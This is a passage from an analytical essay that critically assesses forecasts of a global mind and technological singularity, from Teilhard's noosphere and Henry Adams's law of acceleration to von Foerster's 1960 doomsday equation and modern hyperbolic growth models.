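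Medawar looked for a sensible claim in Teilhard's "radial energy" and suggested that it might mean information in the engineer's sense, since a fertilised human egg contains more elaborate genetic instructions than a bacterium. But the amount of information something holds does not measure how conscious it is. A memory card can hold far more information than a honeybee's genome, yet people don't conclude from this that the card is aware.

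Medawar also found no evidence that evolution has a main track. Teilhard pointed to the growth of nervous systems, set plants aside because they have none, and was evasive about insects. In Medawar's summary, the trend towards bigger and better brains occurs in every line of evolution, "except only in those in which it does not occur". Anyone who looks only at the ancestors of humans will see brains growing, because that line was chosen for ending in a species with a large brain.

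Medawar also objected that Teilhard and Huxley were confused in believing that evolution defies the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in an isolated system does not decrease. The Earth is not isolated, because it receives sunlight. Order can increase in one place if disorder increases by more elsewhere, as when a refrigerator cools its contents by heating the kitchen.

Medawar complained that Teilhard had no grasp "of what makes for proof", though Medawar himself did not work out how to test the theory. A test is hard to find because Teilhard allowed any amount of radial energy to go with any amount of tangential energy, and said that the effect on physics would become noticeable only in beings as complex as humans. No measurement of energy in ordinary matter could therefore disprove the existence of radial energy.

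Some of the review is mere abuse, such as the remark that Teilhard appealed to people educated far beyond their capacity for analytical thought. But friendlier readers also found the book vague. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi admired some of its passages. In his 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he wrote that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm because it avoided so many decisive issues. Huxley was unsure whether "noosphere" meant thinking people and their activity or the ideas and institutions among which they live. He would have preferred to call complexity a precondition of mind rather than its cause.

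Science Musings (2002) defends Teilhard in part. It grants that his theology was fuzzy but says that others, such as the physicist Eric Chaisson, have since treated the direction of evolution more rigorously. Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through each unit of mass every second. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, a human body uses one or two, and a human brain uses about fifteen. This meets Medawar's demand for a number, but the number does not measure consciousness, since an electric kettle that draws two kilowatts and weighs two kilograms when full uses 1,000 watts per kilogram.

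Defenders also credit Teilhard with foresight. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy* says that he recognised the outlines of a worldwide computer network when few engineers were thinking about linking computers. He deserves credit for that, but he could see radio and computers spreading around him, and predicting that they would be connected did not require believing in radial energy or the Omega Point.

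### Ten billion units

In a footnote, Teilhard quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had reasoned in 1932 that if a few thousand million cooperating brain cells can produce a mind, then cooperating human beings might produce what Comte called a "Great Being". In *The Global Brain* (1982), the British writer Peter Russell suggested that a new level of organisation appears when about ten billion units work closely together, a number the human population was approaching. On his figures, it takes about that many atoms to make a simple living cell and about that many nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to make a self-aware mind.

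More recent counts, including those of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues for neurons, allow a check.

| Whole | Units | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacterium | atoms | 100 billion |
| Typical human cell | atoms | 100 trillion |
| Dog's cortex | neurons | 0.5 billion |
| Human cortex | neurons | 16 billion |
| Whole human brain | neurons | 86 billion |
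| African elephant's brain | neurons | 257 billion |
| Humanity in 1982 | people | 4.6 billion |
| Humanity in 2025 | people | 8.2 billion |

The number of neurons in the human cortex is fairly close to Russell's figure, but the whole brain has nearly nine times that figure, and a bacterium has about ten times that many atoms. The figure also doesn't mark a threshold for consciousness. Dogs show every sign of feeling pain, with only a twentieth of that number of neurons in their cortex. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and the rare people born without one are conscious.

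In the United Nations' 2024 projection, the world's population passes ten billion around 2060 and peaks slightly above that in the 2080s. The number alone is no reason to expect a new kind of mind then, since a cubic metre of medium sand also contains roughly ten billion grains and nothing new happens when someone adds the last one. Russell did say that the units must be suitably organised, so his argument depends on the organisation. He would need to show that people's connections resemble those between neurons in whatever way produces a mind.

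### Heylighen's global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has tried to describe that organisation. Vidal (2021) calls the global brain "almost synonymous with the noosphere", but Heylighen's account does not rely on Teilhard's radial energy. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed that the World Wide Web could learn as a brain does. Just as a brain strengthens connections between cells that are active together, a website could strengthen the links that people follow most. If many readers go from page A to page B and then to page C, it could add a direct link from A to C. They tested this on 150 common English nouns, initially linked at random. As volunteers repeatedly chose the most closely related word, sensible associations replaced the random ones.

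Heylighen's forecast goes much further than this experiment. He argued in *Return to Eden?* (2015) that a superhuman intelligence would probably emerge within a few decades, spread across people and machines rather than housed in one AI system. He described its powers as practical versions of divine attributes. It would know whatever people need to solve their problems, be available everywhere, supply any product or service efficiently, and aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

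Unlike the Omega Point, this forecast can fail within a lifetime. It would be wrong if well-connected people in the 2050s still could not get reliable answers or basic services, or if a few separate AI systems did most of the world's problem-solving and contributions from everyone else hardly mattered. Access to information has moved in the direction he expected since 2015. His claim about happiness has much less support, because a network that strengthens the most popular links will strengthen links to gossip as readily as links to medical advice.

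Heylighen acknowledged that the transition to a global mind could go wrong through failures that cascade across a tightly connected world, false ideas that spread like parasites, or a conservative backlash. These warnings are reasonable, but if defenders can blame any delay on such disturbances, the forecast becomes as hard to refute as Marx's prediction of a falling rate of profit.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, also describe society as a super-organism but expect its members to stay different. They imagine a network of people, machines and organisations, each with its own worldview, that form temporary coalitions instead of living under nation states. They consider this outcome highly probable if humanity avoids catastrophe and technology makes resources abundant, both very large conditions. Teilhard expected the same growth in connections to end in unanimity, so that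 trend alone is not enough to determine which forecast is right.

### Three claims about collective minds

"Global brain" can mean that a network solves problems better than its members, that it acts as a single agent, or that it has experiences of its own. Writers often conflate these claims, but a group can solve problems well without wanting or feeling anything.

There is good evidence for better collective problem-solving under certain conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet supplied the mathematics in 1785. Suppose that each voter has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and that the voters judge independently. A majority vote among three people is right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority vote among 101 is right only about 2 per cent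 of the time.

Communication can destroy the independence this result depends on. For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as crime figures. When students saw one another's answers, their estimates converged, but the group did not become more accurate. This is a problem for Teilhard, who took growing agreement as a sign of a growing mind.

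Experiments with AI have had similarly mixed results. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with groups of them. Groups with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which the agents could divide among themselves. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

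A single AI model may also gain some of the benefits of a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues found that the text some models write while reasoning resembles a discussion between people with different views. When the researchers strengthened this feature in one model, it solved more arithmetic puzzles. If such gains are general, they weaken the case that the greatest intelligence must be spread across the world.

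To act as one agent, a group needs reasonably consistent beliefs and aims as well as the ability to solve problems. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit show in *Group Agency* (2011) that voting does not guarantee this consistency. Suppose three councillors agree to build a flood wall only if the river is dangerous and a wall would work. Ann believes both things, Ben believes only that the river is dangerous, and Cara believes only that a wall would work. The council then votes two to one that the river is dangerous, two to one that a wall would work, and two to one against building it. Companies and governments have procedures for resolving such conflicts, but humanity as a whole has none, and the internet has not supplied one.

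Groups of AI agents can coordinate without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language models and rewarded them for choosing the same name. The whole population settled on one name, although each model saw only its own recent encounters. But agents can share a convention without sharing an aim, just as drivers who all keep to the left can be going to different places.

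Christoph Riedl looked for something closer to teamwork in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), using a guessing game in which the agents could not communicate. When he gave each agent a distinct personality and told it to consider what the others might do, their guesses complemented each other in pursuit of the common goal. This is evidence that a designer can make a small group act more like a unit, but not that a worldwide network will become one on its own.

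No experiment has shown that a group of people or machines has experiences of its own, and researchers do not agree on how to test for them. Teilhard admitted in 1947 that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared on Earth. But in another essay, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he credited the noosphere with "something in the nature of a super-consciousness".

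Philosophical arguments conflict on whether a society could be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), observed that a large country takes in information, represents itself and reacts to its surroundings. He argued that materialists would accept such abilities as signs of consciousness in a strangely built alien, and asked on what grounds they could deny that the country is conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a contested account of consciousness, implies that a conscious system cannot be part of a larger conscious system. Humanity could then become one mind only if individual people stopped being conscious. That would rule out the Omega Point as Teilhard described it, since he insisted that individual minds survive within it.

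### Religion in secular form

The historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that Kurzweil, like Hegel and Teilhard, treats the history of the universe as an acorn growing into an oak. Bess thinks nobody can verify or falsify such a story, because one would have to stand outside history to see how it ends. He also thinks Kurzweil has no sense of the tragic. Bess sees no fixed destiny in history, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came so close to nuclear war.

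Bess's criticism applies to the belief that the universe has a purpose, which Kurzweil seems to hold. Fisher and Severini recount that Kurzweil writes of technological change as having a "purpose" and calls the singularity humanity's "destiny". When an interviewer asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." But his forecast of a singularity in the mid-2040s is falsifiable, since people alive then can see whether it has happened. Bess also overstates the similarity between Kurzweil and Teilhard. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the matter of the universe, whereas Teilhard expected consciousness to leave matter behind.

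Other writers compare singularity belief with particular religious traditions. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that some roboticists and AI researchers repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people dissatisfied with the present world expect to live in a new one in purified bodies. Minds uploaded to computers take the place of the resurrected dead. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who left evangelical Christianity and later became absorbed in Kurzweil's work, recognises in that work the promises of her former faith. Fisher and Severini credit her with finding a possible historical link between Teilhard and singularity believers. Huxley is a plausible intermediary, since he championed Teilhard and published an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957.

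The usual reply is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Another Catholic priest, Georges Lemaître, proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. But in 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, which a hot early universe would have left behind. Most physicists came to accept what is now called the Big Bang theory.

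That reply does not answer Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who criticise the grounds for the belief rather than its origin. Their paper *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012) argues that people who expect the singularity do so on faith, because nobody has given a rigorous argument for an event so momentous, distant and as yet unseen. Lemaître's theory had consequences that astronomers could look for. Believers in the singularity can answer the paper only with evidence or a better argument.

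The last step of Teilhard's argument has a weakness of this kind. In one of the sentences Medawar quoted at the start of his review, Teilhard writes that the best guarantee of a thing's happening is that it appears to us as "vitally necessary". He relies on the same idea in the 1947 essay, where he argues that people could not go on working if they knew that everything they achieved would perish, and infers that the best of it must somehow survive the end of the Earth. A reader can reject this inference without knowing that Teilhard was a priest, because needing something does not make it happen. Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on growth curves rather than on any such need, so refuting it requires examining the curves.

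## Henry Adams and Heinz von Foerster: growth curves with a final date

Others had used growth curves to date a break in history before Kurzweil did. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated that human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921, or in about 2025 if an earlier phase lasted a century longer than he supposed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three dates have passed. Adams and von Foerster's group showed their working, so readers can trace each date to the step that produced it. In Adams's case that step was arbitrary. Von Foerster's failure is more instructive because he had a plausible mechanism and a close fit to two thousand years of data.

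### Adams's law of acceleration

Adams (1838–1918) wanted history to have laws like those of mechanics. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he used coal as his measure of progress. He estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Some of this came from better engines, since a ton of coal gave three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings multiply power by 64, so the tonnage of coal must have grown only 16 to 21 times, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years.

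Adams thought ocean steamers confirmed the ten-year doubling period. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic behind 30,000 horsepower, and Adams halved this every ten years to get 234 horsepower for 1835. That figure therefore came from the rule he was checking, not from a ship. The *Great Western*, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1838, had about 750 horsepower, more than twice what his rule gives for that year.

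Adams's evidence was weaker still for earlier centuries. He admitted that the statistics ran out before 1820 and that "theory may assume what it likes" about the eighteenth century, such as a doubling every 25 or 50 years. He then suggested a different formula for the growth of mind, in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. A force of 2 would grow to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four centuries. He chose squares because they were simple and convenient, and said any other formula would do as well.

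A fixed doubling time and repeated squaring lead to very different futures, and Adams had no data that favoured one over the other. He nevertheless described his law as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and thought it would not slacken to suit human convenience. He was treating a trend as a law, a mistake Popper later described. Adams did mention that the mind would reach a limit to its growth if it behaved like a vegetable, but he gave no way of telling whether it behaved like one.

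Adams expected every American who lived into the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power of 1900 by 1,024. World energy use actually grew about tenfold in the twentieth century, and more efficient machines do not come close to making up the difference. Adams was right that power would keep growing, but he overestimated how fast. He was still nearer the truth than the economists he criticised, who had expected growth to give way fairly soon to a stationary economy.

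A discovery could also push events far above his curve. Adams wrote that bombs would double in force every ten years if the rates of progress held, a 16-fold increase from 1905 to 1945. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima that year released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, many thousands of times more than any bomb of 1905.

### The square roots of 1909

Adams got a final date from his second theory, the "Rule of Phase", which he finished on 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances change between states such as ice, water and steam. Adams believed human thought also changes state when it has gathered enough speed and volume.

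Adams placed one such change at about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned thought from religion towards mechanics. A Religious Phase had lasted from prehistory until then, and a Mechanical Phase followed until about 1900. Physicists' work on electricity and radium convinced him that an Electric Phase was beginning. He expected an Ethereal Phase to follow, in which people would think in pure mathematics. He named it after the ether that many physicists still believed filled space.

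Adams first compared the movement of thought to the comet of 1843, which fell towards the Sun, swung round it and flew back. He rejected the comet because it sped up too slowly to match the growth of society's power, which he estimated had increased a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. He then turned to electricity and adopted a "law of squares", under which the average speed of each phase is the square of the previous phase's speed. If the Religious Phase has a value of 36, the Mechanical Phase has 36², or 1,296, and the next has 1,296², or about 1.7 million.

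To date the phases he ran the same rule in reverse, so that each phase lasts the square root of the one before:

1. The Mechanical Phase lasts 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
2. The Electric Phase lasts √300 years, which Adams gave as about 17.5, and ends in 1917.
3. The Ethereal Phase lasts √17.5 years, or about four, and brings thought to its limit in 1921.

If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, which gives Adams's other date of about 2025. Working backwards, he squared 300 and concluded that the Religious Phase had lasted at least 90,000 years.

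The result holds only if one counts in years, because the rule gives a different end date for each unit of time. Three hundred years are also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months makes the Electric Phase last 60 months, or five years.

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 331 days | 18 days | December 1900 |
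| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

A real law of nature gives the same result whatever the unit. A stone takes the same time to fall whether one measures it in seconds or in minutes. Adams's dates, however, depend on his measuring time in years, and the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun has nothing to do with the history of thought.

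Adams's rule also produces new phases forever. Repeatedly taking the square root of 300 gives 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2, and the results approach 1 without ever falling below it. New phases should therefore eventually arrive about once a year. Thought reaches a limit in 1921 only because Adams stopped after the fourth phase.

Fisher and Severini consider Adams a neglected forerunner of singularity writers, and report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. In his essay, this phrase describes the whole twentieth century and comes from squaring 1,296, which gives a large but finite number, while the date comes from the separate calculation with square roots. Adams did not claim to know what would follow. He thought the current of thought might stop flowing, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as a worm's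 change into a butterfly.

Adams may not have meant the arithmetic seriously. He left the real formula to physicists and told them to try new values if the first ones did not fit the facts. In 1910 he published another physical theory of history, a theory of decline based on the second law of thermodynamics. The historian William Jordy argued in 1952 that Adams had distorted and misunderstood the science out of an irrational desire for one simple scheme. In *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, Burich (1987) notes that a few historians instead see him as pushing mechanical determinism to an absurd extreme. Burich himself thinks the law's paradoxes may have appealed to Adams as a riddle to confound his colleagues. If so, the dates were not a forecast, and later writers should not count them as an early success or failure.

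### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster's equation does not have Adams's problem with units, since counting in months changes the constants but leaves the date where it was. It also starts from a reason to expect acceleration. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science*, begin with the usual equation for a population of *N* individuals:

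d*N*/d*t* = *aN*

Here *a* is the number of births minus deaths per individual per year. If *a* stays fixed, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. The result is the S-curve that fruit flies follow in a milk bottle.

The three authors argued that creatures who can communicate may escape this fate. In the language of game theory, fruit flies play against one another, and what one eats another cannot. People can form coalitions, and if these grow large enough, humanity plays as a single person against nature. An extra person is then a partner as well as a competitor, someone who may discover a better crop or help to build a dam. In that case *a* should rise with the population. The authors wrote this as

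*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be found from data. If *k* is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Putting this into the first equation and solving it gives

*N* = *K* / τ^*k*

where *K* is another constant and τ is the number of years left until a particular date. As τ shrinks to zero, *N* becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and the authors called the date "doomsday".

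There is some independent evidence that larger populations produce more inventions. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans reached the other regions some ten thousand years later, Eurasia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia and finally Tasmania. The comparison covers only a few regions, and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. But the ranking is what von Foerster's argument implies, and Kremer found it without fitting a curve.

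### A close fit to two thousand years

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They used least squares, a standard method that finds the values for which a curve passes closest to the points. It gave a *K* of 1.79 × 10¹¹, a *k* of 0.990 and a doomsday of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. So their formula was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The date of Friday, 13 November comes from the decimal 0.87, which corresponds to day 317 of the year. With a margin of five and a half years on either side, the data were too imprecise to identify a month, let alone a day.

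The paper also gives a general formula for how long the population takes to multiply by any number *p*, which is (1 − *p*^(−1/*k*)) τ, where τ is the time left until doomsday. With *k* = 0.99, the doubling time (*p* = 2) is about 0.50τ, so the population always doubles in about half the time left. The scanned paper has 0.445τ, which does not follow from its own value of *k*.

Von Foerster and his co-authors claimed that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. None of these predictions could yet have come true, so their agreement shows only that the older data already pointed to roughly the same date as the newer data, as happens when one curve fits them all.

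Von Foerster and his co-authors also said that their forecast extended the evidence by only 4 per cent, since it added 69 years to nearly two thousand. That is correct for time, but the forecast took the population from under three billion to infinity, whereas the data had covered about thirtyfold growth.

Extending the formula into the past tests its reliability outside its data. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. But it puts a population of one, whom von Foerster and his coauthors called "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then thought the universe was at most 24 billion years old. They noted that the formula assumes people who can communicate, so it loses its meaning in the distant past, but they did not look as hard for a condition that might fail in the future.

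Even within the period covered by the data, other curves fit fairly well. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive chart in which a curve with *k* set to 1.17 and doomsday set to about 2100 still looks reasonable beside the data. The estimates might also share errors, since nobody had counted the world's population in the year 1000. The margin of 5.5 years allowed for scatter in the estimates but not for shared errors.

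### How the population left the curve

The table compares the formula, calculated for the start of each year, with the United Nations' current estimates of the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
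| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. But for 2000, the United Nations' 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion people was nearly right, while the formula was about 0.7 billion too high.

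The formula's failure appears much earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99/τ, so it should have been 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at more than 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined, falling below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. By then the population was so far above the formula's prediction that it took about another twenty years to drop below it.

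Supporters of the equation tracked total population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The 1987 title was accurate, since the population that year was about 8 per cent larger than the formula gives. But it was growing by less than 2 per cent a year, while the formula required 2.5 per cent. Umpleby published "The Scientific Revolution in Demography" in 1990, about four years before the formula's figure overtook the actual population.

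The population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive, not by making parents want more of them. When fewer children died, families chose to have fewer, and contraception and the move to cities added to the decline.

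The equation is weak here because coalitions can raise *a* by lowering the death rate only until that rate reaches zero. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every thousand people. Even if nobody died, growth could not have exceeded 3.5 per cent a year unless birth rates rose, and from about 1999 the formula required more than that. Better living conditions raised *a* while they mainly saved lives, but lowered it once they also led parents to have smaller families. Von Foerster and his colleagues had two thousand years of evidence about the first effect and hardly any about the second.

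Critics made some of these points immediately. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), a set of letters in *Science*, opened an exchange that von Foerster and his two co-authors joined. According to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and absurd, and its authors defended it with spirit. IBTimes UK mentions the objection that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. That objection was sound, and critics could make it without knowing how birth rates would change. It showed that the curve had to fail before 2026, but not that growth would slow as early as it did.

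On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* reported that the forecast had failed because the population did not keep growing exponentially. But the population did grow roughly exponentially, at close to 2 per cent a year, from 1960 to the early 1990s. The forecast required the growth rate itself to keep rising, and it stopped rising in the 1960s.

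### A joke, a warning or a forecast?

Parts of the paper are plainly jokes. The authors call the device that would hold the population steady a "peoplo-stat" and regret that emigrants into space cannot be given a permit to re-enter the Earth. Von Foerster was also a stage magician, and doomsday fell on his 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem.

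Von Foerster wanted people to see population growth itself as the problem. Pessimists at the time feared that food would run out, while optimists trusted technology to feed everyone. Von Foerster and his co-authors sided with the optimists about food, since people had managed to feed themselves through two thousand years of growth. But they concluded that if hunger was not going to stop the growth, people would have to stop it themselves, or their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". They recommended cutting the birth rate to about half, to an average of slightly more than two children per family, and listed heavy taxes on larger families among the measures under discussion.

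The paper's subtitle is also conditional, giving the date at which the population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two thousand years. A further reply, from 1962, is titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen, which is close to Popper's distinction between conditional prediction and prophecy. On this reading, the passing of the date does not refute the paper, because the condition did not hold.

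"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also makes unconditional claims. It concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and it presents the link between population size and growth as a hypothesis supported by its data. Although the infinite population was a joke, the hypothesis was a serious claim about how human populations work, and it was wrong about growth after the 1960s.

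Many readers took the date literally. In *Future Of The Human Race*, the physicist Colin Keay told New Zealand newspaper readers in 1961 that there would soon be standing room only. Head Topics reports that a chemical industry witness cited the population explosion to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides. In 1971 the equation appeared in a US Supreme Court case on abortion, as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to encourage population growth.

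Head Topics also observes that the world did what the authors recommended, since the birth rate has roughly halved. The forecast probably did little to change its own outcome, because birth rates had begun to fall in some countries long before 1960, and most of the parents who later chose smaller families had never heard of von Foerster. The paper may have added to the general alarm that led governments to support family planning, but nobody has measured how much.

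### Hyperbolas after von Foerster

Physicists and economists have continued to fit hyperbolic curves to population and output. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, repeated von Foerster's exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found slow exponential growth at first, then faster growth, and a hyperbola only from about 1700. That hyperbola has its singularity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because population grew in proportion to the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. If he is right, von Foerster fitted a single curve to two thousand years in which growth had different causes at different times.

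A hyperbola is easiest to recognise upside down. If *N* is growing hyperbolically towards infinity, 1/*N* falls in a straight line towards zero. Yakovenko found that since 2000 the line has bent away from zero, as it must if the population is to stay finite. He fitted this bend with a curve that turns the singularity into a peak, again in 2030:

*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

The constant *C* sets the size of the population, and 32 years is the width of the peak. The 32 has little effect far from 2030, where the curve is nearly the old hyperbola, but close to 2030 it keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

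Yakovenko's new curve fits the recent slowdown. It is symmetrical around a peak in 2030, so it puts the population in 2060 at about six billion, the same as in 2000. The United Nations projects about four billion more people for 2060 and, as Origo reports, no peak until 2084. The growth rates already differ, with Yakovenko's curve giving about 0.5 per cent for 2025 and the United Nations estimating more than 0.8 per cent. The United Nations bases its projections on the number of people now at each age, and women who will have children in the 2030s are already alive. This is a better basis for forecasting the next twenty years than the shape of a curve, so a peak in 2030 is unlikely.

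David Roodman, an economist then working for the research funder Open Philanthropy, applied similar mathematics to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His model lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy, as von Foerster's did with population, but adds random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures. When he fitted it to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years, the median projection reached infinity in about 2047. Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable over the long run than a century of steady growth suggests. When he added natural resources that can run out, the model could also produce a collapse.

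Recent decades fit the model badly. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1980, although under the model a larger economy should grow faster. The early data are also weak, because economists estimate world output in 5000 BCE mainly by multiplying a guess at the population by an income close to subsistence. For most of history, a hyperbola in output is therefore largely the population hyperbola again, not a second piece of evidence. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data before 1500 are too poor to show whether growth sped up smoothly or jumped at a few moments such as the Industrial Revolution. If it jumped, there is no smooth curve from which to predict the date of the next jump.

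In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity in modern statistics and asked what would have to happen for fast progress in computing to speed up the whole economy. If computing output grows by 50 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent, total growth is about 2 per cent when computing makes up 2 per cent of the economy, and about 45 per cent when it makes up 90 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on whether buyers and firms shift towards computing as it becomes cheaper, or spend less on it and more on things that remain expensive, such as care for the elderly.

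Nordhaus turned this into several tests. If a singularity were approaching, information goods should make up a rising share of spending, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a growing share of national income should go to owners of capital instead of workers. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income in the United States had risen, but so slowly that the trend would take roughly a century to produce a singularity. His data end before the large investments in AI of the 2020s. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with new figures, and they could show a singularity approaching without relying on guesses about ancient output.

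While Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was starting to accelerate, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked in *1960* (2019) why an earlier acceleration had stopped. He drew most of his answer from conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that for most of history growth fed on itself, because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, first in rich countries and then in most others, parents stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machines replaced some of the missing workers but could not invent better machines. In Alexander's view, the doubling time of the world economy therefore stopped shrinking in about 1960, when population growth stopped accelerating.

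Alexander thought that AI could restore the feedback loop. If a company can buy computers that do research, it can turn money into researchers without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. The AI systems would need to be cheap enough to multiply as the economy grows, but not much cleverer than people. Growth could then become hyperbolic again, though Alexander expected it to meet some other obstacle eventually.

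The obvious objection is that spending has produced many more researchers since 1960, but output has not accelerated. Population growth slowed, but the number of researchers multiplied because countries sent a much larger share of their people to university and into laboratories. Alexander explains this by arguing that the easier discoveries come first and each later one takes more work. If so, AI would have to add researchers faster than discoveries become harder, and would also have to take over the slow parts of research, such as growing crops for a season or following patients for ten years. Alexander gave no date for this, and none follows from his argument, which depends on what AI systems can do and not on extending the growth curve that humanity stopped following in the 1960s.

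## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

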